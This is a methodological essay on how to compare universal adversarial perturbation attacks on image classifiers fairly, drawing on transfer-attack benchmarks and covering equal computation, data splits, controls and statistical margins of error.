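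All five networks are convolutional, and two are nearly identical in design, so a lead on all five is less varied evidence than it seems. They also leave little room for improvement in white-box tests, where the five strongest attacks in DM-UAP's table average between 92.9% and 95.9%. The ranking of those attacks on these networks is therefore weak evidence of which would do best on a network that is harder to fool.

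Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested DM-UAP with vision transformers as surrogates, but every victim was still one of the five convolutional networks, so the tests don't show how well the attack fools transformers. An attack's strength on those older networks may not carry over to transformers, as PSP-UAP's 9.5% fooling rate on DeiT3 showed.

Some comparisons include slightly newer victim models. Dai and Shu tested DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-101, both from about 2017. Fast-UAP's white-box lead over the 2017 algorithm was 9.1 points on DenseNet-121 but only 3.1 on ResNeXt-101, so the size of an improvement can vary even between convolutional networks of about the same age.

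An undated project report from HKHLR, a high-performance computing centre in Hesse, Germany, confirms that universal perturbations also work on more recent networks. One of the two algorithms it tested was effective on every network when it had enough training data, while the other's fooling rate depended heavily on the network. Tests on older networks can therefore still show that a weakness exists, but they are a poor guide to which attack will work best on a newer one.

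Testing DM-UAP on larger models may also require changing the method, because it used about 20 gigabytes of memory on VGG-16. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest that attacks on large models could change only some of the weights. That version would need its own comparison, because the results on the five old networks come from changing all the weights.

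## Running a comparison that others can trust

Papers on image-specific attacks also use weak baselines and give the attacks they compare unequal amounts of computation. In response, several groups have rerun dozens of published attacks under common rules, and much of what they learned applies to universal perturbations too.

### Equal computation can remove a lead

In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) built TA-Bench, which runs more than 30 image-specific transfer attacks under the same settings. They chose 5,000 ImageNet validation images that every victim classifies correctly, set a budget of 8/255 and gave the iterative attacks 100 steps. Ten networks, including five convolutional ones and four vision transformers, serve as both surrogates and victims, and 15 others serve only as victims. The score is the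 victims' accuracy under attack, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

Three published attacks, VT, IR and TAIG, average the gradients from several randomly altered copies of the image at each step. VT computes 20 gradients per step, where a basic attack computes one. For each of the three, Li and colleagues built a simple baseline with the same random alterations and the same number of gradients, but without that attack's new idea. The baselines beat all three attacks. The published gains therefore probably came from altering the images and averaging the gradients.

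The choice of optimiser matters just as much. Li and colleagues searched for a strong combination of existing techniques. The best one adds noise to the image, resizes and shifts it, drops random patches of the perturbation and uses a form of momentum. They then added published methods that take the attack's loss from a middle layer, first to a basic multi-step attack and then to this stronger combination. The table shows average victim accuracy over the ten surrogates:

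| Method added | To the basic attack | To the strong combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 42.4% |
| TAP | 91.3% | 51.5% |
| FIA | 80.1% | 54.1% |
| ILA++ | 79.9% | 41.5% |
| NAA | 72.7% | 42.6% |

Adding NAA to the basic attack lowers accuracy by 18.9 points, but adding it to the strong attack makes no difference. FIA improves the basic attack but makes the strong one worse. Li and colleagues chose the combination by its score on the same ten networks. This favours it slightly, but can't explain a gap of nearly 50 points between the two top cells.

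A new idea for universal attacks needs the same test. For example, changing the surrogate's weights, as DM-UAP does, might add less to an attack that already uses momentum and randomly altered photographs.

TA-Bench also weakens the argument that a generator is worth training because its perturbations might transfer better. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the best generator left the victim models with 52.9% accuracy, while the strong combination left them with 31.1%. All these generators take the image as input, so the result doesn't cover generators that produce fixed patterns.

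### One attack, several versions of the code

An evaluator who reruns a baseline often uses a library's version of the attack rather than the original code. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares 102 implementations of about 20 white-box attacks, taken from six libraries and from the inventors' own code. Each attack is limited to 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately, which is enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. A wrapper around the network counts the passes without changing the attack's code, and after the limit it returns zero gradients, so the attack can keep running but can't improve.

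The attacks in AttackBench look for the smallest change that fools the network on each image. To score them, Cinà and colleagues plot the network's accuracy against the size of the perturbation and measure the area under the curve. A strong attack lowers accuracy quickly and leaves a small area. They also build a reference curve from the smallest successful change that any attack found for each image. The score, called optimality, is

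(B − A) / (B − A*)

where A is the area for the attack, A* is the area for the reference, and B is the area if accuracy never fell. Suppose a network has 90% clean accuracy and the reference curve reaches zero at a change of 8/255. B is then 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. If A* is 2.4 and A is 3.6, the optimality is 3.6 / 4.8 = 75%.

Versions of the same attack differed greatly. The original code for APGD, a widely used attack, had an optimality of 90.9% in one CIFAR-10 test, while the version in the ART library had about 26%. By default, the ART version restarts from five random points instead of one, so it runs out of passes before trying small perturbations. On ImageNet, with a limit on the largest change, the original code had an optimality of 39.1% and the version in another library, AdvLib, had 97%. These two versions use different losses by default, but they performed about equally well on CIFAR-10,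 so the loss may not fully explain the gap.

Cinà and colleagues also report five programming errors but describe only three. One attack crashes if its starting points don't all fool the network, and two others fail because they look up an entry that doesn't exist. The paper's totals also need checking, since it reports 815 experiments but lists 650.

Default settings show what a user gets from each library, but they can make a good attack look bad. An attack's optimality also depends on the other attacks in the benchmark, because adding a stronger attack lowers the scores of the rest.

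The pass counter would work for universal attacks with little change, but the reference curve wouldn't, because it uses the best result for each image separately. Suppose two patterns each fool the classifier on a different half of the images. Choosing the better pattern for each image gives a fooling rate of 100%, though each pattern alone reaches only 50%. A reference curve for universal attacks would have to use the fooling rate of the best single pattern at each budget.

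### Newer attacks that score below older ones

Wang and colleagues tested the most attacks. Their benchmark, TransferAttack, covers over 100 image-specific transfer attacks in six categories, using 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255. Untargeted attacks normally take ten steps and targeted ones take 300. Most attacks use ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and the victims include four vision transformers and five defences.

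Several newer attacks did worse than older ones. VMI-FGSM, which combines VT with momentum, caused errors on an average of 52.7% of images across all the systems, including the surrogate. Ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after it scored lower, including AI-FGTM at 36.3%. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence of unfair comparisons in earlier papers.

However, their own comparison doesn't give the attacks equal computation. Each attack gets ten steps, but VT computes about 20 gradients per step and AI-FGTM's update needs only one. The result shows that AI-FGTM is weaker in its published form, but not which attack would win with the same number of gradients. In TA-Bench, VT lost to a simple baseline when both used the same number of gradients.

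Wang and colleagues list the amount of computation attacks need among the unresolved issues and ask future papers to report it. They also advise against comparing attacks from different categories, since an attacker can often combine them. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, tried 98 such pairs and found that combining two attacks generally made them stronger. Universal attacks also have parts that can be combined, such as the loss, the optimiser and the training images, so a paper that proposes a new loss should keep the other parts fixed. An evaluator who only wants the strongest available attack still has to compare complete attacks.

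### Universal attacks are missing from these benchmarks

None of these benchmarks ranks universal perturbations. TA-Bench and TransferAttack include generators, but those take the image as input. The attacks in AttackBench search for a separate perturbation for each image, and BlackboxBench also defines the perturbation as a function of the image. A fifth benchmark, *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), describes a universal attack called FDUAA, which weakens important features inside the network and strengthens unimportant ones. However, the paper does not include FDUAA among the ten attacks it implements, and it gives no numerical results for any of the ten.

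BlackboxBench has a public leaderboard, and Cinà and colleagues promised one for AttackBench, but both are for image-specific attacks. For universal attacks, X-TransferBench supplies saved patterns and test scripts, but anyone who wants to rank the methods that produce these patterns still has to run a new comparison.

### Declaring the rules first

Before running any attack, the evaluator should write down what the attacker may use, including the surrogate's weights, any real images (even those used only to decide when to stop) and any queries to the victim. The evaluator should also state the budget, the norm and the formula for success. Fixing these in advance keeps the evaluator from later choosing whichever measure favours the new attack.

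Networks with the same name can have different weights and differ in robustness. Wang and colleagues point out that recent ResNet weights in torchvision, a standard library of ready-made networks, were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust than the old ones. They recommend the library's "DEFAULT" setting, which selects the updated weights. But a later update can change which weights this setting selects, so the evaluator should also record the exact file and its checksum.

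Researchers have to specify whether the pattern is added before or after the image is prepared for the victim model. In TA-Bench, the attacked image goes through the victim's usual preparation, which for ResNet-50 means enlarging it to 256 × 256 pixels and keeping the central 224 × 224. With a basic attack made on ResNet-50, this preparation raised the victims' average accuracy from 86.2% to 87.8%, so the attack succeeded about an eighth less often. The same steps would enlarge a universal pattern by 14% and cut off its edges.

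The perturbation can be added to an image already at the classifier's input resolution, which tests the network alone, or before the usual preprocessing, which tests the system people would use. Both tests are reasonable, but their results should be reported separately.

Wang and colleagues recommend saving attacked images in an ordinary format, such as PNG or JPEG, before testing. PNG is the better choice for the main test because it keeps every whole-number pixel value. JPEG compression acts as a defence, so it needs a separate test.

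### Splitting the images and the networks

Testing a universal attack requires three sets of images. A practical split for ImageNet is 10,000 training images to compute the pattern, another 1,000 from the training collection to choose settings, and the 50,000 validation images for the final test. The second set is also used to decide when to stop and which of several patterns to keep. Choosing the pattern that does best on the test images would inflate its score. AttackBench does keep the best perturbation that an attack finds for each image, but this is fair because the attack is meant for that image.

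The victim networks need a similar split between tuning and testing. If an evaluator tries several step sizes and keeps the one that works best on ResNet-152, the attack has been tuned on that network, which is no longer an unseen victim. Li and colleagues tuned the attacks in TA-Bench on 500 separate images and ten networks, then repeated the test on the 15 other networks. Their main conclusions held, although a different pairing of attack and surrogate performed best.

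Tuning can make an attack look better by luck. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and chance varies each score with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 1.9 points above average, compared with about 1.2 points if there were only five settings. If the new attack gets 20 trials and its rival gets one, and the evaluator reports the scores used for tuning, the new attack can appear to win by nearly two points without being any better. The evaluator should give each attack the same number of trials, then rerun the chosen settings with new seeds and new test images.

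### Giving every attack the same resources

All attacks should use the same surrogate weights and training images. Equal computation is harder to arrange because there are several ways to measure it. DM-UAP needs 21 times as many backward passes as plain gradient ascent but only five times the running time. Plain ascent usually runs for 20 epochs, so it could run for 420 if the evaluator matches backward passes but only about 100 if they match running time.

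The evaluator can save each attack's pattern at regular intervals and plot its fooling rate against both the number of gradients computed and the running time, which avoids having to choose a single measure. If one attack leads throughout in both plots, the choice of measure doesn't matter, but if the curves cross, the better attack depends on how much computation is available. A wrapper like AttackBench's can count gradients the same way for every attack.

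### Baselines and controls

The evaluator should next rerun each older attack from its official code, where this exists, to check that it reproduces the published rate. The rerun should use the original paper's network, budget and number of images, even if the main comparison will use others. If the result differs from the published rate by more than the usual variation between runs, the likely causes are the weights, the preparation of the images, the stopping rule or a library's default settings. If the cause remains unknown, the evaluator should report both figures.

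Every table also needs two controls that are easy to run. The first is the stricter kind of random noise, which moves every pixel value by the full budget. The second is plain stochastic gradient ascent with a capped loss, run until the attack stops improving.

A third control should match the new attack in everything except its new idea. For DM-UAP, this control would use the same optimiser, batches and number of gradients, but leave the surrogate's weights unchanged. It is necessary because, in the experiments with VT, IR and TAIG, only comparing against matched baselines showed where the gains came from.

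### Reporting victims by family

Two attacks can change places when the victims change. In TransferAttack, DeCoWA bends parts of the image before each gradient, while L2T learns which transformations to apply. These are their average error rates on undefended victims, without the surrogate:

| Attack | Three convolutional networks | Four vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| DeCoWA | 96.9% | 70.5% |
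| L2T | 93.3% | 79.6% |

A test on convolutional networks alone would have put DeCoWA first, and a test on transformers would have put it well behind.

The simplest way to keep a family with several networks from getting too much weight is to average within each family before averaging across families. VGG-16 and VGG-19 together then count as much as a single network of another design. Results for the surrogate's own family should be in a separate column.

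The full table still has to be available, because a network's family is an imperfect guide to transfer. Zheng and colleagues tested every pairing of 12 networks from four families. Attacks transferred noticeably within every family, but they also transferred well between ConvNeXt, which is convolutional, and Swin, which is a transformer. Zheng and colleagues conclude that similar architecture doesn't reliably predict transfer. They found more successful transfer between networks whose adversarial perturbations followed similar distributions.

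### Releasing the patterns

A universal attack is much easier to check than an image-specific one because the whole attack fits in a small file. A pattern for 224 × 224 colour images with whole-number changes between −10 and 10 takes about 150 kilobytes. The evaluator should publish the pattern from every run, not just the best one, along with the code, seeds and settings.

The predicted label for each test image, with and without the pattern, is equally useful. Storing 50,000 labels takes about 100 kilobytes, and other researchers can use them to calculate any of the measures of success without running a network. AttackBench identifies each test image by a hash, a short code computed from the image's contents. This lets others confirm they have the same images without the evaluator redistributing them.

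### Uncertainty from the test images

A fooling rate measured on a sample of images is an estimate of the rate on all images of that kind. If the true rate is p and the sample contains n random images, about 95% of such samples give a result within

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

of the true rate. At a rate of 50% with 1,000 images, this is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000), or 3.1 percentage points.

| Test images | Margin at a 50% rate | Margin at a 95% rate |
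|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±1.4 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points | ±0.6 points |
| 50,000 | ±0.4 points | ±0.2 points |

Adding a finished pattern to more images takes little work, so there is seldom a reason to use only 1,000. But these margins of error for one saved pattern reflect only the choice of test images, not how much the attack's patterns vary.

Zheng and colleagues repeated their image-specific attacks on five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, with one image from each class. The average results varied little and the ranking stayed the same, so they concluded that one such set is enough. Each new set also required new perturbations, so their experiment repeated the attack as well as the test. Testing a universal pattern on five sets would reuse the same pattern, so it would not show whether that pattern was unusually effective by chance.

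### Uncertainty from the run

To measure how much the patterns vary, the evaluator has to compute new ones. Each run should use a new random seed and a new draw of training images. In this invented example, the evaluator runs attacks A and B five times each and tests every pattern on the same 50,000 images and the same unseen victim classifier. Within each run, both attacks use the same training images.

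| Run | Attack A | Attack B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.4% | 60.4% | +1.0 |
| 2 | 58.9% | 61.2% | −2.3 |
| 3 | 62.0% | 59.5% | +2.5 |
| 4 | 59.6% | 60.9% | −1.3 |
| 5 | 60.6% | 60.0% | +0.6 |
| Average | 60.5% | 60.4% | +0.1 |

Someone who reported only the first run would claim a lead of one point, but the average lead over all five runs is 0.1 points. The five leads have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so their average has a standard error of 1.9 / √5, or about 0.85. With only five runs, the t-distribution gives a 95% interval that extends 2.78 standard errors each way, or 2.4 points. The true average lead could therefore be anywhere from about −2.3 to +2.5 points.

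Narrowing that interval to one point each way would take about 17 runs. That is feasible for plain gradient ascent, which took 28 minutes per pattern on VGG-16, but 17 runs of DM-UAP would take about 40 hours. An evaluator who can't do that many runs can still report the five results and say that the attacks are too close to rank.

The variation can be much larger in transfer tests. The results for ten patterns from the NAG generator had a standard deviation of 8.5 points on a network that NAG had not used. With that much variation, the average of five patterns would have a 95% interval of about ±10.6 points. NAG's training rewards variety, so other attacks may vary less, but a table with one run per attack can't show whether they do.

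### Comparing two patterns on the same images

A paired comparison of two patterns on the same test images uses only the images where one pattern fools the classifier and the other doesn't. Images where both patterns succeed or both fail don't show which is better.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, both patterns fool the network on 460 and neither does on another 460. Pattern A alone succeeds on 50, and pattern B alone on 30. The fooling rates are 51% and 49%. Treating them as results from separate samples gives A a lead of 2 points with a margin of ±4.4, which is no evidence of a difference. The paired margin is approximately

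1.96 × √(50 + 30) / 1,000

or ±1.8 points, so the lead is probably real for this kind of image. McNemar's test uses the same 80 images and asks how often a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly as 50 to 30. The answer is about 3% of the time.

The failures of real patterns can overlap even more. The two VGG-16 patterns described earlier failed on 1,282 and 1,307 of the 50,000 validation images, with 1,028 failures in common. Their fooling rates differ by 0.05 points. The margin of error is ±0.20 points if the evaluator ignores the pairing and ±0.09 if the evaluator accounts for it. The difference is smaller than either margin, so there is no sign that either pattern is better.

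A paired test on images compares two saved patterns, not the attacks that made them. In the first run of the invented example, A led by one point on 50,000 images. If exactly one of the two patterns fooled the classifier on 5,000 of those images, the paired margin would be about ±0.3 points, and A's pattern would clearly be better, even though the five runs give no reason to prefer attack A.

To compare the attacks, the evaluator should calculate one difference for each run and analyse those differences, as in the table of five runs. Ten victims tested with the same two patterns give ten related results, so the evaluator should average them, family by family, into one difference for that run. Treating them as independent would make the interval far too narrow.
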